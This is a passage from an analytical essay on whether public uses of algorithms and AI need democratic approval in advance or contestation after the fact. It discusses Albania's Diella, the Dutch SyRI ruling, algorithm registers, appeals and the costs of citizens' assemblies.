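An invented case illustrates the objection about moral short-sightedness. A city asks residents whether police should use live facial recognition at the railway station. The residents discuss theft and their own privacy. Nobody mentions asylum seekers, who pass through the station but were not invited, or the low-paid workers abroad who labelled the training images. The residents approve the system, and their approval makes it harder to raise the concerns they overlooked.

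This could happen, but councillors and engineers have blind spots too, as the unexamined default threshold of one half shows. A varied group of citizens may or may not notice more than a committee of specialists. The worry is most serious where a favourable public verdict would replace other safeguards, such as courts and basic rights, and much less serious where those safeguards remain.

Himmelreich's last objection is that democracy is "not well-equipped to afford a proper response" to injustice and oppression, even though many arguments for democratising AI start from cases of discrimination, such as hiring software that disadvantages women. A majority can vote for discriminatory policing, and a rejected job applicant will probably get more help from discrimination law than from an assembly.

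Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process that gave oppressed groups effective representation would probably reduce such injustices. They call this plausible but give no evidence for it. They also say that the objection is only about outcomes, while the main reasons for democratisation are about how people treat one another.

Lin gives a better answer in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024), which treats algorithmic injustice as a matter of unjustified power as well as biased output. One of her examples is a program widely used in American hospitals that gave fewer medical resources to Black patients. On Lin's account, better scores would not fully cure the injustice, because the patients would still depend on engineers and managers over whom they had no control. Sharing control would address that dependence directly, whether or not it improved the scores.

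The right remedy depends on the kind of injustice. Himmelreich is probably right that statutes and courts should come first when a result is discriminatory, but it is hard to see how anything undemocratic could remedy unaccountable power. Lin also notes that Himmelreich criticises only direct and broad participation in governing AI. Others use "democratizing AI" to mean cheaper access to AI tools or easier entry into AI development. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the label's appeal shields a practice from scrutiny.

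Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) offer a more general defence in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight common "traps", sceptical arguments that look plausible but rest on misconceptions, and argue that each can be resisted. They grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks and ask only that people not dismiss it too early or for bad reasons. One can accept all of that and still agree with Himmelreich that the burdens of a particular consultation would outweigh its benefits.

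### Letting results decide

Instrumentalism is the view that a way of deciding is justified by the quality of its results. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) illustrates the contrast with other views through two possible reasons to prefer democracy to rule by experts (epistocracy). Experts might serve the public badly, or their rule might be a form of domination, which would be wrong even if they served the public well. Instrumentalists accept only the first kind of reason. They may support public participation where it improves decisions, but they will drop it if something else works better.

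Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its results. A criminal trial, for example, is meant to convict the guilty and nobody else. No procedure manages this every time, so it seems natural to defend one by showing that it gets the right answer often enough. Wielinga and Buijsman, who reject instrumentalism, describe a recent defence of it by Holm. Holm argues that when an algorithm helps decide which patients to refer, its legitimacy depends entirely on accuracy and fairness, and above all on accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly accept differences between groups if the overall consequences are best for society.

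Instrumentalists can add that the public is not well placed to judge. Most voters never expect to meet a child protection investigator, so they have little reason to study the software that investigators use. Officials are often tired or biased, and a few are corrupt. If a program would make half as many serious mistakes as the staff it assists, families would suffer from the extra mistakes while the agency spent two years consulting people before using it. This is a powerful argument against slow approval, at least where there is good evidence that the program is that much better.

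König and Wenzelburger, in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, first published in 2020, doubt that the argument carries over to politics. A lender can train a model on past loans because it knows which borrowers repaid. Data scientists call such known outcomes the ground truth. No comparable record exists of correct decisions about abortion or the distribution of wealth, because citizens disagree about which decisions are correct.

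König and Wenzelburger also point out that it is often hard to tell whether a policy caused a result. Robberies may fall for reasons unrelated to a new policy, or the policy may work and supporters of the other party may refuse to believe it. Political decisions also often arise in circumstances too unusual for a model to learn from. They conclude that software can help governments choose means to an agreed goal but should not choose the goal. They see democracy as partly a way of finding out what the goals should be and changing them later.

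An instrumentalist can still argue that there is a right answer without an agreed standard, since people can disagree about abortion even if some answers are better than others. But the disagreement creates a practical problem for the instrumentalist, who wants good results to justify a system to the people subject to it. When those people disagree about the goal, telling them that the system achieves it will persuade only those who already shared it.

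Instrumentalism is much more convincing when people agree on the goal. Holm's case suits it because doctors and patients both want to find the disease, and later tests often show who had it. Many disputed government systems are different. In König and Wenzelburger's example, predictive policing might lower crime while restricting civil liberties, and only the crime is easy to count. Technical skill doesn't settle how to weigh crime reduction against civil liberties. An essay from Publix similarly complains that many people let technology companies decide alone how to deploy AI because only these companies supposedly have the know-how, resources and speed to win an international race.

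### Albania's virtual minister

Public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services, looks like a favourable case for instrumentalism, since hardly anyone openly defends bribery. On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister in charge of all public procurement, which is worth more than a billion dollars a year. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

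Parliament hardly discussed the idea. When Rama presented the virtual minister there, opposition members shouted and banged their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services, and more than a year later it does not choose suppliers. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that it was technically still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses was suing the government, saying she had agreed only to their use for the website assistant. The government denied wrongdoing.

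Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August nobody had been indicted, and that the contract for Diella itself was not among the suspect tenders. The government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee procurement.

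In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, announced when AI would enter procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported this only as "within autumn", but *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gave the aim as autumn 2027. On 17 November 2026 (the date given in Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama*), Prime Minister Rama presented a new procurement model and said that work on the new electronic system was only now ready to begin. Diella would oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, but the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* adds that people will continue to make the decisions. This plan is much more modest than the one Rama announced in 2025.

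Albania has not yet tested whether procurement by an AI is more honest than procurement by officials. For 14 months the government defended the project by citing results it had only forecast. Instrumentalists should find this defence unsatisfactory too, because they hold that a system gains legitimacy only by producing good results.

Rama also gave figures that weaken the argument that Albania needs Diella. He said contracts negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and only 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If these numbers are right, Albania made most of its progress before AI had any role in choosing suppliers. But a low share of uncontested contracts is compatible with a good deal of corruption, because officials who rig a tender usually want it to look competitive.

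The investigation shows why a program that cannot be bribed still needs to be checked by somebody outside the system, even if only results matter. People write its criteria, maintain it and control the data it receives. An official could favour a friend's company by adjusting the specification before the software compared any bids. The government says Diella's decisions will be open to audit, which would help if the auditors were independent of the agency that runs Diella.

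Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, raises a different objection in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). He thinks better design could fix many familiar faults of algorithms, such as bias and opacity, but he worries that government can become too efficient. In a liberal democracy, officials argue with their superiors, delay orders they think wrong and sometimes refuse them, and this friction makes it harder for anyone to abuse power. He uses "algocracy" for a government in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, and "algoarchy" for one in which this friction has disappeared. In his view, rows of isolated workers clicking "approve" would not prevent an algoarchy, because they have no real chance to argue.

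Livermore allows that Albania may be a reasonable place to rely more on algorithms, given its record of corruption. Yet even procurement can be political. An official who gives a contract to a relative is corrupt, but giving contracts to a newly established community can help bring it into politics. An algorithm might not distinguish between the two. A governing coalition could also lock in criteria that look neutral but make it harder for local officials to build alliances against it.

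The contract example is not very persuasive. A parliament that wants to support new suppliers can say so in the published criteria, and officials who use unwritten discretion to help one community can just as easily use it to shut out another. Livermore is more convincing about refusal. Staff who receive an unlawful order can resign, leak it or work slowly, whereas, he writes, "an algorithm will always salute sharply". Tests of accuracy on ordinary cases do not measure this advantage of human staff, because it matters most under a bad government. An instrumentalist could try to include it, but would have to estimate the chance of a rare and terrible event.

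Resistance by officials is still not democratic oversight, because voters cannot remove a civil servant who delays an elected minister's policy, whether the delay protects citizens or obstructs them. Livermore's argument supports keeping human officials in government more than it supports consulting the public.

### What people accept

Defenders of automation may say that the public does not much care about procedure as long as the results are good. Some survey evidence is consistent with this. König and Wenzelburger cite a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, in which about 30% of citizens in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could imagine intelligent machines replacing their politicians. They add that nobody knows whether these people trusted machines or were fed up with politicians.

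Experiments can better separate the influence of procedure from that of outcome by varying the two independently. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a study by Martin and Waldman (2022) of how the grounds for an algorithmic decision and its outcome affect whether people see it as legitimate. When the grounds were arbitrary or morally objectionable, people did not regard the decision as legitimate, whether the outcome was good or bad. When the grounds were acceptable, they judged good outcomes more legitimate than bad ones. Wielinga and Buijsman report the direction of these effects but not their size, so their account cannot show how much better an outcome must be to make up for a weaker procedure.

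The result may still be compatible with instrumentalism. Participants judged single outcomes, but they may have disliked bad grounds because a system that relies on them will make more mistakes over time. Someone who gets a loan because of her star sign can see that she was lucky and that the next applicant may not be. The goods-division experiment by Lee and colleagues leaves a similar doubt, so neither study shows conclusively that people value fair procedure for its own sake.

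Research on courts and workplaces going back to Thibaut and Walker in 1975 found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the process was fair, even if they lose. Some studies found that people value being heard even after the decision is final. Measuring legitimacy by asking people how they feel can therefore be misleading. An agency could sign a contract, hold a sympathetic hearing a month later and improve its ratings, although nothing said at the hearing could change the contract.

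People can also withhold approval for poor reasons. A council might openly debate a well-tested program and approve it by a proper vote, and half the city might still reject it because they dislike the party that proposed it. Often the public has no opinion because it has no information. Few people in Britain can have had a view on the police's threshold for facial recognition matches before journalists reported it in 2025, so their silence didn't mean they approved of it.

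Wielinga and Buijsman nonetheless use perceptions as evidence about what makes a procedure fair, which is reasonable up to a point. If most people object to arbitrary grounds even when they benefit from the decision, anyone defending a theory that ignores grounds has to explain why those people are mistaken. But such an explanation may exist, and a survey cannot rule it out. Instrumentalists have even less reason to rely on public approval, because a program can be popular and still get most of its hard cases wrong.

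## The case for challenge after the fact instead of approval in advance

Most people have no opinion about a welfare agency's risk score until it flags them, which gives them a strong reason to find out how it works and to object. Democratic oversight could therefore take less effort if, instead of consulting everybody beforehand, agencies introduced systems under existing laws and people had effective ways to challenge them afterwards. Supporters of this view can agree with Himmelreich that a general duty to consult would waste effort, and with Stone and Mittelstadt that good results do not by themselves give anyone a right to rule. They think people can control a power they never approved if they can challenge it and sometimes win, so their case depends heavily on whether people can do this in practice.

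### Citizens as editors

The best-known theory behind this view comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as the absence of domination. On his account, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that person is kind and leaves her alone. Governments interfere all the time, and they could do nothing if every citizen had to consent first. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit therefore argues that a public decision is not arbitrary if citizens can effectively contest it whenever it conflicts with their interests and ideas, even if they did not consent to it.

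Pettit (2004), in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, treats democracy as a way of giving power to the reasons that a people publicly recognises, rather than to the people's will. Such a system can miss a policy that those reasons support, or adopt one that they do not. Elections mostly guard against the first mistake, because parties win votes by taking up neglected concerns, while contestation guards against the second. In the chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit compares voters to indirect authors of the law and individual challengers to its editors. Challengers cannot veto a law, but they can get an impartial hearing, in which they may lose.

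Unelected judges and auditors can arguably be part of democratic control. In *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International*, Pettit (2005) argues that few of us would call a country democratic without independent courts, even if its elections were faultless. In a lecture, Pettit (2024) also counted electoral commissions, statistics bureaus and central banks among the bodies that help give citizens control. A data protection authority could qualify on the same grounds.

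The theory suits settings where deliberation in advance would take too much time or money, because a challenge requires neither until somebody objects. Dutch public bodies had listed 1,450 algorithms by June 2026. A parliament that held hearings on five a week would need more than five years to cover them all, and agencies would have changed many of the systems by then. Challenges also draw on knowledge that nobody has when a system is launched. A claimant with irregular work may be the first to notice that the software counts some of her wages twice.

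Pettit's own position is broader than "challenge instead of approval" and less convenient for officials. He keeps elections, and he counts consultation before a decision as one way to contest it. His conditions are also demanding. Citizens need reasons they can dispute, a channel for disputing them and a forum that will respond. For software, this roughly means a public register of systems, notice to the person affected, reasons, an appeal, independent audits and courts. Each depends a good deal on the one before.

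### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Nobody can challenge an automated system without knowing it exists. In November 2021, the British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public repository for describing such systems. The Dutch government later launched its Algorithm Register.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Central departments and some associated bodies, under government policy | Nobody under a general law, though ministries have made promises to parliament |
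| Earlier count | 59 records (May 2025) | 675 entries (January 2025) |
| Later count | 125 records (April 2026) | 1,450 entries (June 2026) |
| Main gap | Councils and police forces need not publish | Many municipalities have published nothing |

The British register started very slowly. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government blog Data in government, counted 59 records in May 2025. Departments had added 53 of them in the previous year, after publication became compulsory. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the later total at 125 and reports that departments met a target to record every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but the target left out the public bodies associated with departments and any tools that departments had failed to identify. Tesseract Academy's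 *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a third-party collection, has since counted 136 records from 73 bodies.

The Dutch register is much larger, mainly because it includes local government. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), 513 organisations had joined by June. Amsterdam had published 69 entries and Rotterdam 28. Maastricht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. In September 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the Dutch interior ministry, told parliament that it did not yet favour a legal duty to register. Instead, it asked the government's internal auditors to check the entries for quality and completeness. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report in a trade publication for municipalities, described the entries as incomplete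 and bought-in algorithms as a blind spot.

Neither total shows how complete a register is, since nobody has a reliable count of the systems in use. The Dutch tax office is a rare case where partial figures exist. According to a 2025 finance ministry letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the office had 84 algorithms in the category it was working through. It had dealt with 39 of them, which produced 35 published entries.

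Both countries also allow exceptions. The British *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. The Dutch government has told the Tweede Kamer that agencies may withhold all or part of a risk-selection algorithm, which picks out files for closer checks, if fraudsters could exploit the details. This concern is fair for individual risk indicators, but it is a poor reason to hide that the system exists. A blanket exception would remove from the register many of the systems people have most reason to challenge.

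### From notice to appeal

The public can learn from a register that an agency scores claimants, but a claimant needs individual notice to learn that her own score led to an investigation. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority set five conditions for using automated risk selection without a specific law. Agencies must look for discrimination beforehand and test for it regularly afterwards. A human must be meaningfully involved before any legal effect follows, the selection must have no other significant effect, and the person concerned must be able to know about the selection if a decision follows.

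Dutch agencies do not generally meet the last condition. The interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) responds to a small study in which public bodies said that their decisions do not mention risk selection, though some were working on it. They also said that an employee always examines the file before deciding, so the law does not treat the selection as a fully automated decision. The study relied on the agencies' own accounts, and the ministry warns against generalising from it, but agencies have little reason to say falsely that their decisions do not mention risk selection.

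The same bodies said that they neither keep nor share the selections. The ministry sees this as protection, because an old suspicion cannot be held against someone later. It may also leave a claimant without evidence that the software singled her out.

Someone who receives notice then needs reasons specific enough to dispute. "Our system found an increased risk" gives a claimant nothing to answer, but if the reason is "we recorded two employers in March", she can correct a mistake with a payslip. To dispute the rule as well as the facts, she would also have to know why a second employer counts as suspicious and how much weight it carries. Some models are too opaque for anyone to tell her.

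An appeal lets a person give her reasons to someone who can change the decision. Green's evidence about human checkers suggests that an appeals officer who sees the risk score may defer to it, as the first official did. The appeal is therefore more useful if the officer can review the facts afresh and has no stake in the software's success.

Auditors can find patterns that don't show up in individual appeals. If a program investigates immigrants twice as often as other claimants with similar finances, each immigrant sees only their own investigation, which may look reasonable. An auditor with thousands of files can detect the disparity, provided that the register lists the system and the agency has kept records. Courts can then use her findings and, unlike an auditor, can usually force the agency to stop.

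### The SyRI case

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) shows how far a court can go when several of the earlier steps are missing. Social affairs ministry officials devised it in 2014 to find fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Public bodies would agree on a project, usually in one neighbourhood, and pool their data, which by law could cover 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, education and debts. A separate organisation replaced names with codes, linked the records and ran a risk model over them. The ministry's inspectors then examined the people or addresses the model had flagged, and the participating bodies received reports on those who still looked suspicious. These reports carried no penalty themselves but could start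 an investigation.

Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. The organisations included human rights lawyers, privacy campaigners and a council representing people on benefits. *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (Jacobson, 2020) reports that the largest Dutch trade union federation also took part. According to a commentary published by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief that warned of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

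In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it, but said that a state using new technology has a special responsibility to strike a fair balance with privacy. A risk report could significantly affect someone's private life even if no penalty followed.

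The court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding force because it was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them, so the court could not check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. This particularly worried the judges because the projects had taken place in so-called problem districts, where a model might treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The law also did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them, which made it hard for them to defend themselves.

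This ruling is good evidence for the contestatory view. Secrecy would have defeated an individual appeal, but it was the main reason the collective challenge succeeded. The case also counts against relying on approval in advance, because Parliament had amended a statute to authorise SyRI and this did not protect the people in those neighbourhoods.

Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal, and the ruling became final. But nearly six years had passed since officials devised the system. The court had also objected to this legislation and its secrecy without ruling out risk scoring in general. Dutch agencies still select files by risk, and the interior ministry's letter shows that they still tend not to tell people about it.

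### What British parliamentarians found

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, spent more than a year examining whether the law protects people from harm by AI. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), concluded that the law does not protect people from such harm.

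Much of the report concerns the steps described above. The committee found that it is often unclear why an AI system produced a result, and that people often do not know that AI has been used on them. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. A worker who believes her manager singled her out will probably complain about the manager, and nobody will check the software.

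People who do find out may have nowhere to take a complaint. Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the others, and the committee warned that this leaves people without redress. Large developers can also pass legal liability to the organisations that use their products. These organisations are often smaller and less able to spot a fault, so a victim may win a case against an organisation that could not have prevented the harm.

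The committee wants an AI bill and a single regulator to which people could take their concerns. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The bill would oblige organisations that use a significant system to disclose it and give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). That would help with notice, but explaining what a system is for does not explain why it picked out a particular person.

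Besides better ways to challenge decisions, the committee recommends requiring prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights and making some uses illegal. Pi and Proctor (2025) argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that AI regulation concentrates too much on prevention, but they too want redress to complement prevention rather than replace it. The British government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November 2026. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

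### When people do not appeal

Even if everyone received notice, reasons and a fair hearing, many people would still not appeal. In the United States, for example, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to cover treatment in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

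Software did not make all of those decisions, and the unchallenged refusals may have been wrong less often than the appealed ones, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Still, roughly 300,000 appeals succeeded, while more than 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If only one in nine of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, the insurers left about as many errors in place as they corrected. A manager who looked only at the number of appeals might think the system was working well.

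People on benefits may well be less likely to appeal than patients, who often have a doctor to help them. Appealing takes time, confidence and some skill with forms, so Himmelreich's fairness objection to public participation also applies to individual appeals. It may apply even more strongly, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal, so a lottery can't correct the imbalance.

Some people cannot appeal because they never learn that they have lost anything. The Dutch benefits service uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. A parent whom the algorithm overlooks gets no offer. If she receives a large bill months later, she can appeal against it, but she is unlikely to think of appealing because she wasn't offered an adviser.

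An appeal also comes after the harm. If the harm is a lost payment, the agency can repay it with interest. It cannot so easily undo an eviction that followed two months without money, and it cannot give a child back the months she spent in care because of a mistake. Suspending a decision while someone challenges it solves part of this problem. German administrative law does this by default, though with many exceptions, including for some benefits. Suspension works less well when the investigation itself does the harm, or when delay would leave a child in danger.

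A successful appeal may also leave the rule unchanged. The strict setting at the hypothetical welfare agency led it to investigate 3,800 innocent people. If a tenth of them appealed and all won, 380 people would clear their names and 3,420 would not. The tribunal would have found that 380 claimants had reported their income correctly, but it would not have considered whether the threshold was fair. The same threshold would pick out the same sort of people the next year.

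One person's challenge can still affect other people's cases. The woman who took her case about SCHUFA to court won a ruling that applies to credit scoring across the EU, because the judges had to interpret the law and not just check her file. But an agency that fears such a ruling can give each claimant with a strong case the money she seeks before a court rules, and she then has no reason to continue.

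### Challenges that need no victim

Defenders of contestation can reply that these are objections to relying on individuals, and that Pettit's editors can work together. In a collective action, an organisation challenges the system on behalf of everyone it affects. SyRI's opponents did not have to find a resident whom the model had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard because the government was not obliged to tell residents anything. A single ruling also protected people who would never have appealed. But it took seven claimants, a trade union and about two years in court to stop one system. Campaigners can bring only a few cases like this, so they will tend to choose large and notorious systems over ones like a small town's debt-collection software.

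Ombudspersons, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, could investigate more problems if they did not have to wait for a complaint. Those in Wales and Northern Ireland can open investigations on their own initiative, but the local government and parliamentary ombudspersons in England cannot. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights thought this power would make systemic failings easier to find.

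Audits have the widest reach, because an auditor can examine a system that nobody has complained about. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which has been supervising the tax office for several years, said that the office had so far scrutinised only three of 100 algorithms (Drimble, *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht*, 2026), which no taxpayer could have discovered by appealing.

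An algorithm can stay in use after an audit finds serious flaws in it. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which cannot issue judgments despite its name, reported such flaws in the algorithm that the benefits service used to find parents at risk of debt. Staff who investigate misuse could read advisers' notes on their conversations with the parents, so parents who had accepted help might have been supplying evidence against themselves. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing de Volkskrant, reported on 5 December 2026 that the service was still using the algorithm and had not registered it. The finance ministry had promised that the service would register its algorithms in 2026.

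The scheme was meant to help parents, and more than 1,800 had accepted the offer by June 2024, so switching it off at once might have done more harm than good. An auditor could have the power to set a deadline for the service to fix the flaw or stop. Audits with that power would answer much of the objection that few people appeal. They would also begin to resemble approval in advance, though they would come later, and an agency that expected a strict audit would be wise to have the system checked before launch.

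Audits and courts still have to measure a system against an existing standard. SyRI failed because it breached the right to private life. If the government had published the model, notified residents and shown that the system did not discriminate, SyRI might have survived. A resident who simply thought her town should not score its poorer neighbourhoods for fraud would then have had no case. She would have needed a council or parliament willing to switch off a lawful system, and Pettit leaves that kind of decision to electoral politics.

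## What public deliberation costs and whether it can be made cheaper

A council can find out whether residents accept a lawful system by asking some of them to study it. Snohomish County, in Washington State, did something similar in spring 2026, when its civic assembly, a type of mini-public, considered whether and how the county government should use AI (*Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, KNKX radio, 2026). The members met over three weekends and agreed on 35 recommendations, which councillors say they will consider making law. The council publicly recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, 2026). Officials who call public deliberation too expensive rarely say how much such an assembly would cost or what they are comparing it with.

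### What an assembly costs

Mini-publics vary widely in size and length. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes citizens' councils, in which 15 people meet for a day or two, and citizens' assemblies, in which about 100 people meet for about 20 days. That is roughly 15 to 30 person-days for a council and about 2,000 for an assembly.

| Mini-public | People | Days | Person-days |
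|---|---|---|---|
| Small citizens' council | 15 | 1–2 | 15–30 |
| RSA jury on automated decisions | 25–29 | 4 | 100–116 |
| Snohomish County assembly on AI | 29–40 | 6 | 174–240 |
| Large citizens' assembly | about 100 | about 20 | about 2,000 |

KNKX reported that the Snohomish assembly had 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began the work, so the other 11 may have dropped out.

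Assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, *AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). Costs varied widely between two national assemblies on climate change. Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, had 108 members and a budget of about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members and cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. The French members met for seven three-day sessions, while the British members met over six weekends, partly online. The difference in length explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, since the French convention cost about six times as much per member.

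An assembly on AI with 40 members would cost about £190,000 at the British cost per member. That estimate is probably too low, because some costs hardly depend on the number of members. Even for a small panel, organisers need expert speakers and facilitators, and they have to find the members. In Snohomish County, organisers posted 15,000 letters to recruit 40 people.

A government could easily afford one assembly at €500,000, but it could not sensibly hold one for each of the 1,450 algorithms on the Dutch register, at a total cost of €725 million. There may also be too few experienced organisers. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD database of 733 representative deliberative processes from 1986 to October 2023, about half the number of algorithms on the Dutch register alone.

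### The time citizens give

These budgets leave out most of the value of members' time. New America estimates that the Snohomish assembly took more than 1,000 hours of members' work, or about 25 hours each for 40 people or 34 each for 29. If members value their time at $30 an hour (an invented figure), each gave up time worth between $750 and about $1,000. For a 20-day assembly with seven-hour days, the figure would be $4,200 each.

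The loss is also uneven, because some members lose pay as well as free time. Kyi and colleagues suggest that organisers could pay for travel and childcare and compensate members for time off work, much as courts compensate jurors. Snohomish County's members received a stipend. At $30 an hour, paying for all 1,000 hours would cost $30,000, a small part of a budget in the hundreds of thousands. So organisers can address one part of Himmelreich's objection about resources, unfairness to poorer participants, at fairly low cost, even if the whole exercise remains expensive.

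The burden of repeated consultation is harder to reduce with money. If every algorithm on the Dutch register had its own 40-member assembly, the assemblies would need 58,000 people and about 1.45 million hours. Most of the country's roughly 18 million residents would never take part, but agencies would want to hear from the people each system affects. Someone who receives housing, childcare and disability benefits might get three invitations in a year and would have good reason to ignore the third.

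In their work on consent to data collection, Kyi and colleagues propose limiting this by holding one assembly for each purpose, such as improving websites, rather than one for each company. Each assembly could accept the practice, reject it or set conditions. Governments could similarly hold a single assembly on scoring benefit claimants for fraud and apply its conditions in every municipality. Its members could say how many needless investigations they would tolerate for each overpayment found, and auditors could check whether a program stayed within that limit. The assembly would miss flaws specific to one town's software, though. Kyi and colleagues would also convene a new assembly, with new members, whenever the technology or the law changed.

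### When deliberation pays for itself

Whether an assembly is too expensive depends on what it might prevent. Suppose an agency is considering a panel before it launches a program. Let *p* be the chance that the program has a serious flaw, *r* the chance that the panel finds the flaw and gets the agency to fix it, *H* the harm the flaw would otherwise do, and *C* the cost of the panel. The expected saving is *p* × *r* × *H*, so on financial grounds the agency should convene the panel if

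*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *r* is 30% and *C* is 500,000. If the flaw would do 50 million of harm, which is much less than Robodebt did, the expected saving is 750,000 and the panel is worth its cost. If the flaw would do 5 million of harm, the expected saving is only 75,000, and the agency would do better to spend the money on something else. The panel breaks even when the harm is about 33 million.

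The agency could also choose a smaller, cheaper panel that is less likely to find the flaw. Suppose this panel costs 50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding it. The table gives each panel's expected saving minus its cost.

| Harm the flaw would do | Small panel | Full assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −25,000 | −425,000 |
| 20 million | +50,000 | −200,000 |
| 50 million | +200,000 | +250,000 |
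| 100 million | +450,000 | +1,000,000 |

On these numbers, neither panel is worth holding for harms below 10 million. The small panel is the better choice between 10 and 45 million, and the full assembly is better above that. This is the basic case for ranking systems by their stakes. Treating all systems alike would either waste money on software that sorts pothole reports or spend far too little on software that decides who gets benefits. Canada's directive already does some of this ranking through its levels of impact.

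Systems should be ranked by total harm, since a billing error of 25 for each of two million people adds up to 50 million. An auditor or some other outside body should at least check the classification, because the agency pays for the panel while other people suffer most of the harm. An agency protecting its own budget therefore has a reason to call its system low-risk.

Nobody knows *p* and *r* precisely, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 1% of programs have a serious flaw, the full assembly breaks even at 167 million, and if 20% do, at about 8 million. An official could therefore pick numbers to suit the conclusion. The rule is still useful because an official who says deliberation is too expensive has to say which number makes it too expensive.

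The chance *r* should include only flaws that nobody else would have found and fixed. Forty residents are unlikely to notice a coding error, and a competent auditor might find it for much less money. They are more likely to notice that a rule makes no sense for people with irregular work. *r* also depends on whether the agency acts on what they say. If it ignores half of the panel's findings, *r* halves and the assembly breaks even at 67 million instead of 33 million. Panels are therefore poor value for an agency that habitually ignores them, but only because it ignores them.

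Delay is also a cost. If a good program would prevent 200,000 of harm a month, a six-month wait adds 1.2 million to *C*, more than twice the price of the assembly. Agencies can avoid much of this delay by holding the assembly while they test the software.

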